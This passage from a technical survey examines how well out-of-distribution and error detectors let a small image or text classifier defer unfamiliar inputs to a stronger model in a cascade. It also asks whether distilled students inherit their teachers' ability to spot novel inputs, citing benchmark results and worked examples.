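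Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods on batches of 200 images. MSP and max logit added little or nothing to the classifier's running time, but nearest neighbour and, in their implementation, ASH could increase it by orders of magnitude.

### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Many recent detectors use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs to match pictures with descriptions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. A method called NegLabel adds a long list of names outside the familiar classes:

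*score = Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) / (Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σ exp(nⱼ/τ))*

Here sᵢ is the picture's similarity to the i-th familiar name, nⱼ is its similarity to the j-th added name, and τ is a temperature. A picture that fits the added names better than the familiar ones gets a low score.

The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds names that lie far from sample pictures of the familiar classes. It also converts suspicious pictures seen during use into new entries on the list. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) refines this by keeping the new entries away from the familiar classes. Each conversion takes 30 optimisation steps, which is a lot of computing for a model meant to need little.

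Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1K*, tested 21 detectors on conventional classifiers with extensive pretraining. The last row below averages their results for EVA02-L, a 305-million-parameter image classifier, using the best-scoring detector for each collection. The near and far collections are essentially the same as in the other rows.

| Detector | Near FPR@95 | Near AUROC | Far FPR@95 | Far AUROC |
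|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, confidence over class names | 79.0% | 0.601 | 68.5% | 0.848 |
| CLIP, NegLabel | 69.5% | 0.752 | 23.7% | 0.949 |
| CLIP, Xu and colleagues | 65.4% | 0.822 | 17.0% | 0.967 |
| CLIP, Yang and colleagues | 57.9% | 0.827 | 13.0% | 0.969 |
| EVA02-L, best detector | 25.0% | 0.947 | 9.4% | 0.976 |

AUROC is the safer comparison here because papers compute FPR@95 in opposite directions. EVA02-L is well ahead on near-OOD images, but some of them were not new to it, because its training included the labelled categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which SSB-hard takes its classes. A small model without that training would not have this advantage.

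Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set. The original labellers had assigned each image to one of the 1,000 classes, but closer inspection showed that it belonged to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. On these images, EVA02-L's best FPR@95 was 65.0% and its best AUROC was 0.842. FPR@95 here is the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, so a cascade would answer 65 of every 100 OOD images and defer 35. It would also defer 5 of every 100 familiar images. On NINCO, the same classifier would answer 17 of every 100 OOD images. ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters, which is closer to the size of a typical small model. Even with its best detector, it would answer 80 of every 100 images in the harder test.

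Such differences may not show up in AUROC, because it averages over all thresholds and a cascade uses only one. On another collection, EVA02-L had almost the same AUROC, 0.833, but would have answered only 48 of every 100 novel images.

The experiments with added names suggest that the hard images are hard because the detectors lack names for the objects in them. Across eight CLIP-style models, scores based only on familiar names missed 77.8% of the images on average. Adding names of close relatives of each familiar class, generated by a language model, reduced that to 58.6%. Adding the images' true names reduced it to 13.8%. The models' features were mostly sufficient to distinguish these objects once the right names were supplied, but an operator can't list names for inputs nobody has anticipated.

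### Test sets chosen in advance

ODIN's performance relative to plain confidence has depended heavily on the test set. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images held out from each OOD collection they then tested it on, and it beat plain confidence by a wide margin. In OpenOOD, which uses separate categories for validation, it did worse than plain confidence on both CIFAR-10 groups. Tuning may not be the main reason, since Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. Zhang and colleagues also left out some of the original test sets because obvious artifacts made the images easy to detect.

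Newer results have similar weaknesses. OpenOOD takes its ImageNet validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test sets. Yang and colleagues chose their settings on four collections that include iNaturalist and Textures, the other two far test sets in the table. Zhang and colleagues report that outlier exposure helps mainly when the test images resemble the training outliers. For CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.883 on near OOD images, which included a collection similar to the outliers, and 0.814 on far ones, which are usually easier to detect. An operator who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like will probably get worse results than the benchmark scores.

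Some errors in the test sets instead make detectors score worse than they should. Older OOD collections contain pictures of familiar classes, and a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them.

### New inputs and wrong answers

A detector can also succeed on a benchmark by flagging inputs that the small model would have answered correctly. In the earlier example of 9,900 familiar inputs and 100 new ones, suppose the small model gets 6% of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect novelty detector defers the 100 new inputs but none of the 594 familiar ones that the model gets wrong, which a cascade also needs to catch.

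To test detectors under covariate shift, Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and resampled pictures to the familiar ImageNet test set. The near AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points because they tended to flag these pictures as unfamiliar. The benchmark counts these flags as errors, but some of them may be useful in a cascade, since the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on the mixed set, compared with 76% on the ordinary one. AUROC for novelty doesn't measure whether the classifier got the flagged pictures wrong.

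Studies that score detectors on catching errors rank them differently from studies that score them on catching novel inputs. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores across many sources of failure and found that a simple softmax baseline did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence across medical datasets, and concluded that OOD detection is not a reliable proxy for detecting misclassification. Li and colleagues object to using feature distances even to detect novelty, because an input can have unusual features without being OOD.

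Shin and Kim suggest why plain confidence performs well compared with feature distances. Most of these distances largely measure how well an input fits one class rather than another, which confidence already captures, so combining the two adds little. They found the part of the features outside the main directions of variation more useful, the same part that ViM uses. Their detector measures how far this part of an input's features is from the same part for training images in the predicted class, then combines that distance with confidence. It matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set. The gains were larger for networks whose confidence was less reliable, which is encouraging for small models, though in one controlled comparison they were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC.

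Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, instead keep the two signals separate, accepting an answer only if a novelty score and a confidence score each pass their own threshold. With the best pair of thresholds, this does at least as well as either score alone, because setting one threshold low enough removes its effect. On the OpenOOD collections, using the novelty score alongside confidence helped considerably with far OOD inputs but little with near OOD inputs.

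## A classifier of cats, trucks and aeroplanes that is shown a dog

Softmax confidence and feature distance both depend on what a network learned for its training task. Li and colleagues showed what such a task can leave out by training a small image network, a ResNet-18, on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: cats, trucks and aeroplanes. It reached 95% accuracy on test images of those classes. When they gave it photographs of dogs, its features for them overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

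The training task explains the overlap. Suppose the network has three features, which measure fur, wheels and wings. Cats have the features (1, 0, 0), and so do dogs. The distance from a dog to the average cat is then zero, and the dog also gets a cat's confidence, because the network computes its class scores from the same three numbers. A fourth feature for the length of the muzzle would help to separate the two animals. But fur is already enough to tell a cat from a truck or an aeroplane, so learning about muzzles would barely reduce the training loss. (A game-playing agent described later has features that omit a coin for a similar reason.)

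*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) summarises a general version of this idea, Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, detectors register the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A dog has all the features the network uses to recognise a cat, so the detector has no missing features to register.

Li and colleagues conclude that most detectors measure the wrong thing, either unusual features or uncertainty about the label, instead of whether the input comes from a different distribution. They accept that detectors can do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that no way of computing the score will remove every error.

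### When the features omit the difference

To measure this failure in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to distinguish familiar ImageNet photographs from novel ones by their features. They trained it on labelled examples and tested it on held-out images from both groups. An operator couldn't deploy the oracle, because it needs examples of novelties that haven't arrived yet. Li and colleagues use its AUROC to estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, and they call the shortfall from 1 the irreducible error.

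Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled the hardest of the test collections, *ImageNet-OOD*, which has 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. They took the photographs from the larger collection that contains ImageNet's own, so the two sets differ in subject but hardly in style. They also removed ambiguous classes by hand. When Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers on this collection, even the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly.

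"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last layer's features. A more flexible classifier might extract more from those features, and an earlier layer might still contain information that the last one has lost. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) recommends using the deepest layer before the parts of the network built only for the known classes. A developer could try the same with a small model, since it computes the earlier layers anyway.

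In some fields, the features seem to contain very little information about whether an input is familiar or novel. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. The best detector without access to novel examples averaged an AUROC of 0.531. Even probes trained on novel examples averaged only about 0.60 on one group of datasets, although they came close to 1 in individual cases.

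### When irrelevant features hide the difference

A detector can also miss a difference that the features do contain. Suppose familiar inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature direction, and novel inputs differ only by a shift of 4 in one direction. A detector that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.995. A detector that sums squared distances has an AUROC of about 0.88 over 32 directions and about 0.61 over 768, the number of features in ViT-B/16. The shift adds 16 to the sum on average, but ordinary variation across 768 directions gives the sum a standard deviation of 39.

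Li and colleagues estimated this loss by using novel images to help choose the Mahalanobis detector's directions. They found the main directions of variation in the familiar and novel features combined, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best result. AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the oracle.

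But which directions are useful depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD made it considerably worse on pictures of textures and on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are also designed to discount unhelpful directions, but they select those directions using only familiar data, and on the transformers they gave little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

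In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured a similar gap independently of Li and colleagues, and described the two findings as reinforcing each other. Balachandran measured how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labels recovered the novelty signal with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap. When the novel inputs were posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the labelled classifier reached 0.882, while every ordinary detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

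Balachandran also found that a very bad score can have a much simpler cause, which is that the supposedly novel class was in the training data. On a set of scanned documents where that class was memos, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, because it correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This cannot explain the result for dogs, since the three-class network had no dogs in its training set.

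### Doubt about the label

Confidence fails wherever the features of novel and familiar inputs coincide, but it also fails for a separate reason, which is that it measures doubt between known labels. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a computer on it. Li and colleagues found that networks are much less confident on these photographs than on others, even though the photographs are familiar by any definition. Confidence-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6. A cascade would defer many of these photographs, and the stronger model might have no better way to choose between two correct labels.

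Confidence can also stay high on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained another small network to tell cars from trucks, and its confidence on dogs was indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks. With networks trained on all of ImageNet, every confidence-based score the group tried did about as well as chance at detecting pictures of striped textures as unfamiliar.

They then tested 14 image models, from ResNet-18 to very large transformers, on three collections of novel images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence also accepted 66.5% of the novel ones on average. Max logit, energy and entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the labels) each accepted more than 60%. A cascade that used any of these scores would let the small model answer most of the novel images, all of them incorrectly.

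The results for language look worse, though they are harder to interpret. BART, a language model, was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. Li and colleagues then gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. The four scores accepted 95–96% of the SNLI pairs, as a random score would at this threshold. For QNLI, the paper's text gives a figure above 92%, but its table shows 83–88%.

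SNLI consists of sentences from image captions, but the task and its three labels are the same, so BART could get many of the pairs right. Accepting those pairs counts as a mistake in novelty detection but would save money in a cascade. The reported results don't include how many of the accepted answers were wrong, which an operator would need to know.

### Changing the training

Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Detection improved on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look quite different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy on familiar classes also fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training when the pictures were altered or came from a different source.

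In a cascade, the effect of that loss would depend on the network's confidence on the pictures it now gets wrong. If confidence is low, the cascade defers those pictures and the operator pays for more calls to the stronger model. If confidence is high, the cascade returns more wrong answers. Overall accuracy does not show which happens.

Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network had learned to separate keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, which did little to train it to put a hamster in the extra class.

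A third approach is to represent uncertainty about the network's parameters, for instance by training several networks and comparing their answers. The uncertainty in their averaged prediction then has two parts:

*entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement*

Suppose two networks must choose between "cat" and "truck". If both give 50% to each label, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from uncertainty about the label. If one gives 99% to "cat" and the other gives 99% to "truck", the entropy is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it come from disagreement between the networks. If both are shown a dog and give 99% to "cat", their average prediction has almost no uncertainty of either kind.

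Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, because more data narrows the range of plausible parameters. With unlimited data it would disappear, even though novel inputs would still exist. They illustrated this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that had a Bayesian last layer, which reduces overconfidence far from the data. As they added training data, the classifier got worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

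An exception to this argument is a feature that is zero on every training input. No amount of familiar data can determine its weight, so the uncertainty returns when a novel input activates the feature. But the network must have such a feature, and the cat, truck and aeroplane network apparently has none that responds differently to dogs.

### Larger models and broader training

Broad pretraining can supply features that training on the final task alone would not produce. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the near out-of-distribution test. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 21,000 classes, reached an AUROC of 0.96 with the Mahalanobis detector, up from a previous best of about 0.85. The researchers scored about the same as the transformer when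 they tried the task themselves.

The gain depended on the network as well as the data. With comparable pretraining, a ResNet-50 scored only 0.817, while a much larger ResNet scored 0.901. That is discouraging for a cascade, because its small model may not have the capacity for all the extra features. Labels also mattered, since a transformer pretrained without them scored 0.888, while one pretrained with them scored 0.931, even though the two were about equally accurate on CIFAR-100.

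Li and colleagues agree that pretraining generally helps, but say that part of the benefit may come from the model having already seen the supposedly novel classes. Among the 54 models they compared, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same collection. ImageNet-21K also contains many kinds of dogs, cars and aeroplanes, so the CIFAR-10 classes were hardly new to Fort and colleagues' transformer. This is still an advantage for an operator, as long as the pretraining data covers the new kinds of input that appear in use.

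They also tested how much scale helps, using twelve models. The largest, a version of DINOv2, has more than a billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, its irreducible error was still over 5%, meaning that the oracle misranked more than 5% of pairs of one familiar and one novel image. The share of novel images accepted at a fixed threshold can be larger. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means accepting about 25% of novel images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every scale.

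Broad training can be of little help in detecting new classes within a single subject area. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) used a broadly trained teacher network as a detector for eight specialised image collections. The detector's average FPR@95 was 1.09% on images from other domains, but 81.21% on new classes from the same domain. A small model that specialises in one kind of image may well encounter new classes from its own domain more often than images from other domains.

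*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they had been trained, and found that accuracy didn't reliably predict how well they detected novel inputs either.

### Modelling how common an input is

A generative model might seem to avoid these problems, because it can estimate how probable an input is without labels. An operator could train one on the small model's training data and defer any input to which it assigns a low probability density.

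Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the average difference is about 3,300 bits. A cascade with this rule would defer the familiar photographs before the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

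Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result partly to how much the images vary. If a bell curve describes the training data, density is highest in the middle. Images with a similar average but less variation lie closer to the middle, so they get a higher density than the training images.

One proposed fix is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Points drawn from a standard bell curve in d dimensions nearly all lie at a distance of about √d from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but a point there would be very unusual. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) found cases where this test also fails. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR images overlapped so much with those of faces that no threshold could reliably reject one group and keep the other. Li and colleagues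 object that the test depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. A point at the centre is unusual in its distance from the centre, but it looks normal if the test measures the average of its coordinates, which should be near zero.

A one-dimensional example shows that even a perfect density model can fall short of the best detector of novel inputs. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data is centred on 0, and using its density as a score gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre to −2 makes it a poor description of the data but raises the AUROC to 0.921, which is practically the maximum. The correct model wrongly flags an input at −3 as novel, because such an input is rare among familiar inputs, even though it is far rarer among novel ones.

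The relevant quantity is the ratio of the two densities:

*p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar) = exp(2x − 2)*

This ratio is about 0.0003 at x = −3 and about 55 at x = 3, although both points have the same density under the familiar data. If the novel inputs were centred on −2 instead, the two values would swap. Zhang and Wischik likewise argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled test. But it requires an assumption about the novel inputs, which a model of the familiar data cannot provide.

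Density works better when the model describes features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a small generative model on the features of existing image networks. Its average AUROC over four ImageNet test collections was 0.932 with DINOv2 features, against 0.931 for the nearest-neighbour detector. It scored 0.872 with features from an earlier network, DINO, and 0.638 with features from another, MAE. Pixels were evidently a large part of the problem, but the choice of features mattered far more than the choice between density and distance. A density model would also fail on features from the network that represents dogs as cats.

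### When the likely novelties are known

Novel inputs are much easier to detect when the operator knows what they will look like. Fort and colleagues added a simple classifier to their pretrained transformer and trained it on a few examples of the novel classes. With one image per class, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.96 to 0.987, and with ten it reached 0.995. With CLIP, the names of the novel classes alone were enough to reach 0.948. A classifier like this adds almost no computation to a small model. But it needs features that distinguish the novel classes from the familiar ones, so a developer who wanted the three-class network to recognise dogs would probably have to retrain the network itself.

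The examples should also resemble the inputs that arrive later. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared three sources of outliers for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested the networks on a separate collection. Artificial images made to resemble the familiar classes helped most, followed by CIFAR-10 photographs and then house numbers, but all three were better than none. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that suitable examples can be hard to find, for instance for translation from a language with few speakers.

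A cascade can at least collect new training examples as it runs. If the stronger model or a person recognises that a deferred input is of a new kind, the operator can add it to the next round of training. The small model doesn't defer unfamiliar inputs that it answers confidently, so the operator would also need to send a random sample of its answers for checking.

### Errors instead of novelties

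Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch a network's errors, whether or not the input is new. Errors are also easier to define than out-of-distribution inputs. When the researchers brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. There was no obvious point at which the images became out-of-distribution, but in most cases it was still clear whether the network's answer was right.

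They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every familiar one. In most of 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers. The share of missed errors depends on how many novel inputs the test contains. In the earlier cascade example, with 100 novel inputs and 594 errors on familiar ones, a perfect detector would miss 86% of the errors.

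Softmax confidence works better for this purpose than its poor performance on dogs might suggest. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared nine scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, averaging the results over 13 networks. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.798 for separating new classes from familiar ones, and no other score beat it by as much as 0.01. It was the best score for separating wrong answers from right ones when every novel image counted as an error, with an AUROC of 0.869 compared with 0.841 for max logit.

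Max logit had been slightly ahead on new classes, at 0.805. Yang and colleagues traced the reversal to familiar images that the networks misclassified. Max logit ranked the novel images about the same as confidence did, but it gave these misclassified images higher scores. Higher scores help in a novelty test, because the images belong to known classes, but in a cascade they mean keeping wrong answers that the stronger model might have corrected.

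Guérin and colleagues suggest a simple improvement for detectors that learn what familiar features look like: leave out the training examples that the network itself gets wrong. For one such detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were justified. It would not help with the dogs, because the features of a dog that the three-class network labels as a cat match those of cats it labels correctly, which the detector would still learn from.

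## What a distilled student inherits of its teacher's ability to spot new inputs

A small network with no feature for telling dogs from cats might acquire one through distillation, if its teacher has it. The usual training loss does not require this:

*loss = (1 − α) · mismatch with the true labels + α · mismatch with the teacher's probabilities*

Developers compute both terms of the loss on a fixed set of inputs, usually familiar ones, so training doesn't require the student to match the teacher on other inputs. The student also has less capacity, so it can easily fail to learn features that barely reduce the loss.

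Suppose a teacher uses both fur and muzzle length to identify cats. It gives ordinary cats a 99% probability of being cats, and gives dogs 60%. If every cat in the training set gets 99%, a student that uses only fur matches the teacher perfectly in training but then gives dogs 99% too. If the teacher instead gives a few long-muzzled cats 85%, the student can match those probabilities only by learning something about muzzles, which would probably lower its confidence on dogs as well. Plain "cat" labels don't contain this information. A teacher's probabilities can therefore, in principle, carry information about inputs missing from the student's training set, but finding out how often they do takes experiments.

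### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

A student could inherit its teacher's accuracy on novel inputs, its calibration, or its ranking of inputs by confidence, with novel ones below familiar ones. A confidence threshold depends mainly on this ranking, which can be good even when calibration is bad. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and reports 60% confidence when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 50% defers every error and keeps every correct answer.

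### The same network with and without a teacher

The broadest evidence on novel classes comes from the same researchers' *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (2023), which covers 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and uses softmax confidence as the novelty score.

The benchmark takes its novel classes from ImageNet-21K, excluding ImageNet's own 1,000 classes and any that overlap with them. ("Bear" is excluded, for example, because ImageNet includes "brown bear".) For each classifier, it measures the average confidence on 150 images of each novel class and sorts the classes from lowest to highest. It then picks eleven groups of 1,000 classes at regular steps along the list, from level 0, the easiest, to level 10, and tests the classifier on 50 other images per class. The difficulty levels are therefore specific to each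 classifier. By contrast, an older collection, ImageNet-O, consists of images chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, and all the other classifiers beat ResNet-50 on it.

At level 10, every classifier was close to guessing. Some classes were hard for nearly all of them. For example, every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, an ImageNet class that viceroys closely resemble.

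Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and training, except that only one network in each pair learned from a teacher. Distillation consistently improved detection of novel classes. For most difficulty levels above 3, it helped more than pretraining on ImageNet-21K, even though ImageNet-21K contains the supposedly novel classes. Pretraining helped more at the easier levels.

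Accuracy was the best predictor of how well a classifier detected novel images, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This is a disadvantage for a cascade, because its small model is usually the less accurate one. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level. How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar images was a better predictor in that group, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77. An operator can measure this without any novel images.

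These comparisons suggest that a developer who needs a small classifier should distil it, but they don't show how much of the teacher's ability survives, because they compare the student with the same model trained without distillation, not with the teacher. Some of the benefit may not be inherited. Galil and colleagues found that, on familiar images, distillation improved both calibration and the ranking of errors even when the teacher was much worse than the student at both. They leave open why this happens.

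### Students of a single teacher

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and distilled each into a student with the same architecture. Teacher and student had similar AUROCs on every unfamiliar dataset.

They then improved some of the teachers with outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about miscellaneous images. The students trained only on familiar images, with the teacher's probabilities as part of the target, and still gained most of the improvement. Most of these students were as large as their teachers, but one was a DenseNet with 1.1 million parameters, half as many as its teacher. Its AUROC was 0.942 on house numbers, the same as the teacher's, and 0.933 on handwritten digits, compared with the teacher's 0.843. This is the most direct evidence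 against the worry about untrained inputs, though halving the parameters is fairly mild compression.

The students also recovered the accuracy their teachers had lost through outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the teacher's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6% when it trained on outliers, and the student reached 76.8%.

Label smoothing, a common training technique, shows that the details of the probabilities matter. It mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every label, so a cat's label might become 91% cat and 1% each of nine other classes. Lee and Cheon point out that this is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that is equally unsure about every input. The right amount of smoothing made the networks better calibrated and usually more accurate, but any amount made them worse at detecting novel inputs, because it lowers confidence on the inputs that should have high confidence.

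### Students of an ensemble

Results are less encouraging when the teacher is an ensemble, a group of networks that predict by averaging their outputs. In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, Englesson and Azizpour (2019) trained single networks to reproduce an ensemble's average prediction on CIFAR-10. The students' probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's on familiar test images, but the students were more overconfident than the ensemble on unfamiliar images of house numbers. Englesson and Azizpour published histograms of this difference but no AUROC, so it's hard to say how much it would harm a cascade.

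They also found a simple way to narrow the gap. Developers usually crop and mirror training images for variety, and give each altered image the label that the teacher gave the original. Running the teacher on each altered image instead gives the student a wider range of teacher outputs to copy. Deeper students also had better probabilities on familiar images, but making the teacher's networks deeper had little effect on the student.

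*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) measured accuracy, calibration and ranking together. The teacher was an ensemble of 100 image networks, and each student was a single network of the same kind. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with scenes from LSUN and objects from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar images. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

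| Model | Error | Calibration error | AUROC, LSUN | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 6.2% | 1.3% | 0.945 | 0.918 |
| Single network, no teacher | 8.0% | 2.2% | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| Ordinary student | 6.7% | 2.6% | 0.890 | 0.869 |
| Dirichlet student | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.915 | 0.886 |
| Dirichlet student, extra images | 6.9% | 2.2% | 0.944 | 0.913 |

The ordinary student kept most of the ensemble's advantage in accuracy, but it was worse at detecting novel images than a network trained without a teacher. The same happened when the familiar data was CIFAR-100, but not when it was Tiny ImageNet.

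Averaging is one possible reason, because it hides whether the members disagree or all share the same doubt. Disagreement is more typical of a novel input, and a student that copies the average cannot learn the difference. Malinin and colleagues therefore trained students to output a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a whole spread of possible predictions. With two classes it has two parameters, α₁ and α₂, and the average probability of the first class is

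*α₁ / (α₁ + α₂)*

Parameters of 50 and 50 describe an ensemble whose members all predict roughly 50%. Parameters of 0.5 and 0.5 also average 50%, but describe one whose members mostly predict close to 0% or 100%. Total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. Disagreement between members accounts for less than 0.01 bits of it in the first case and 0.44 bits in the second.

But averaging can't be the whole explanation. The AUROCs in the table use the entropy of the average prediction, which the ordinary student was trained to copy, so a perfect copy would have scored 0.945 on LSUN. The student evidently copied the average well on familiar images and poorly on novel ones. Malinin and colleagues note that ensemble members disagree less on their training data than on fresh data, which leaves the student few examples of disagreement to learn from.

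The extra images in the last row address this problem. They are CIFAR-100 photographs labelled by the ensemble, and nobody has to mark them as unfamiliar. With them, the Dirichlet student almost matched the ensemble. The same images did not help the ordinary student when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, but in the reverse experiment, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the extra images, its AUROC on LSUN rose from 0.738 to 0.806. This method relies on the teacher's outputs for inputs that are also new to the teacher. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), earlier work had not directly addressed whether such outputs remain reliable targets.

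It is not clear why distillation hurt detection here and helped in the ImageNet comparison. The experiments differ in their teachers, data and scale, and none isolates the cause.

### Language models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, used a realistic size gap between teacher and student. The teacher was BERT-base, a text model with 12 layers of 768 features, and the students had either 6 layers of 768 features or 4 layers of 256. Their method changes the teacher's probabilities before the student copies them. They first retrain the teacher to be less certain on examples that are difficult for it. Then, where the teacher's top answer is wrong, they move some of that answer's probability to the right one. With their settings, if the teacher gives 60% to a wrong answer and 30% to the right one, the student is trained to match 39% and 51% instead.

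The novelty test used customer requests to a bank as the familiar data, and the unfamiliar data included CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. This method's AUROC was 0.945, compared with 0.791 to 0.939 for three other ways of distilling. Its FPR@95 was 24.2%, compared with 30.1% for the best alternative. By the usual definition of FPR@95, a student set to answer 95% of familiar requests would still answer about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones.

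The change in confidence on errors was larger. When students trained with the other methods misclassified a banking request, their average confidence was 75% to 86%. With the new method it was 28%, so a confidence threshold could catch far more of the errors. The experiment shows that the distillation method matters, but it doesn't show how much the student inherited, because Kim and colleagues give no novelty scores for the teacher.

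*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) scored both teacher and student. The teacher runs Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on a weighted set of prompts and averages the answers. The student is the same model fine-tuned to answer in one pass, which made it 11 to 36 times faster. The speedup comes from running the model fewer times, so the experiment doesn't test what a smaller model can retain.

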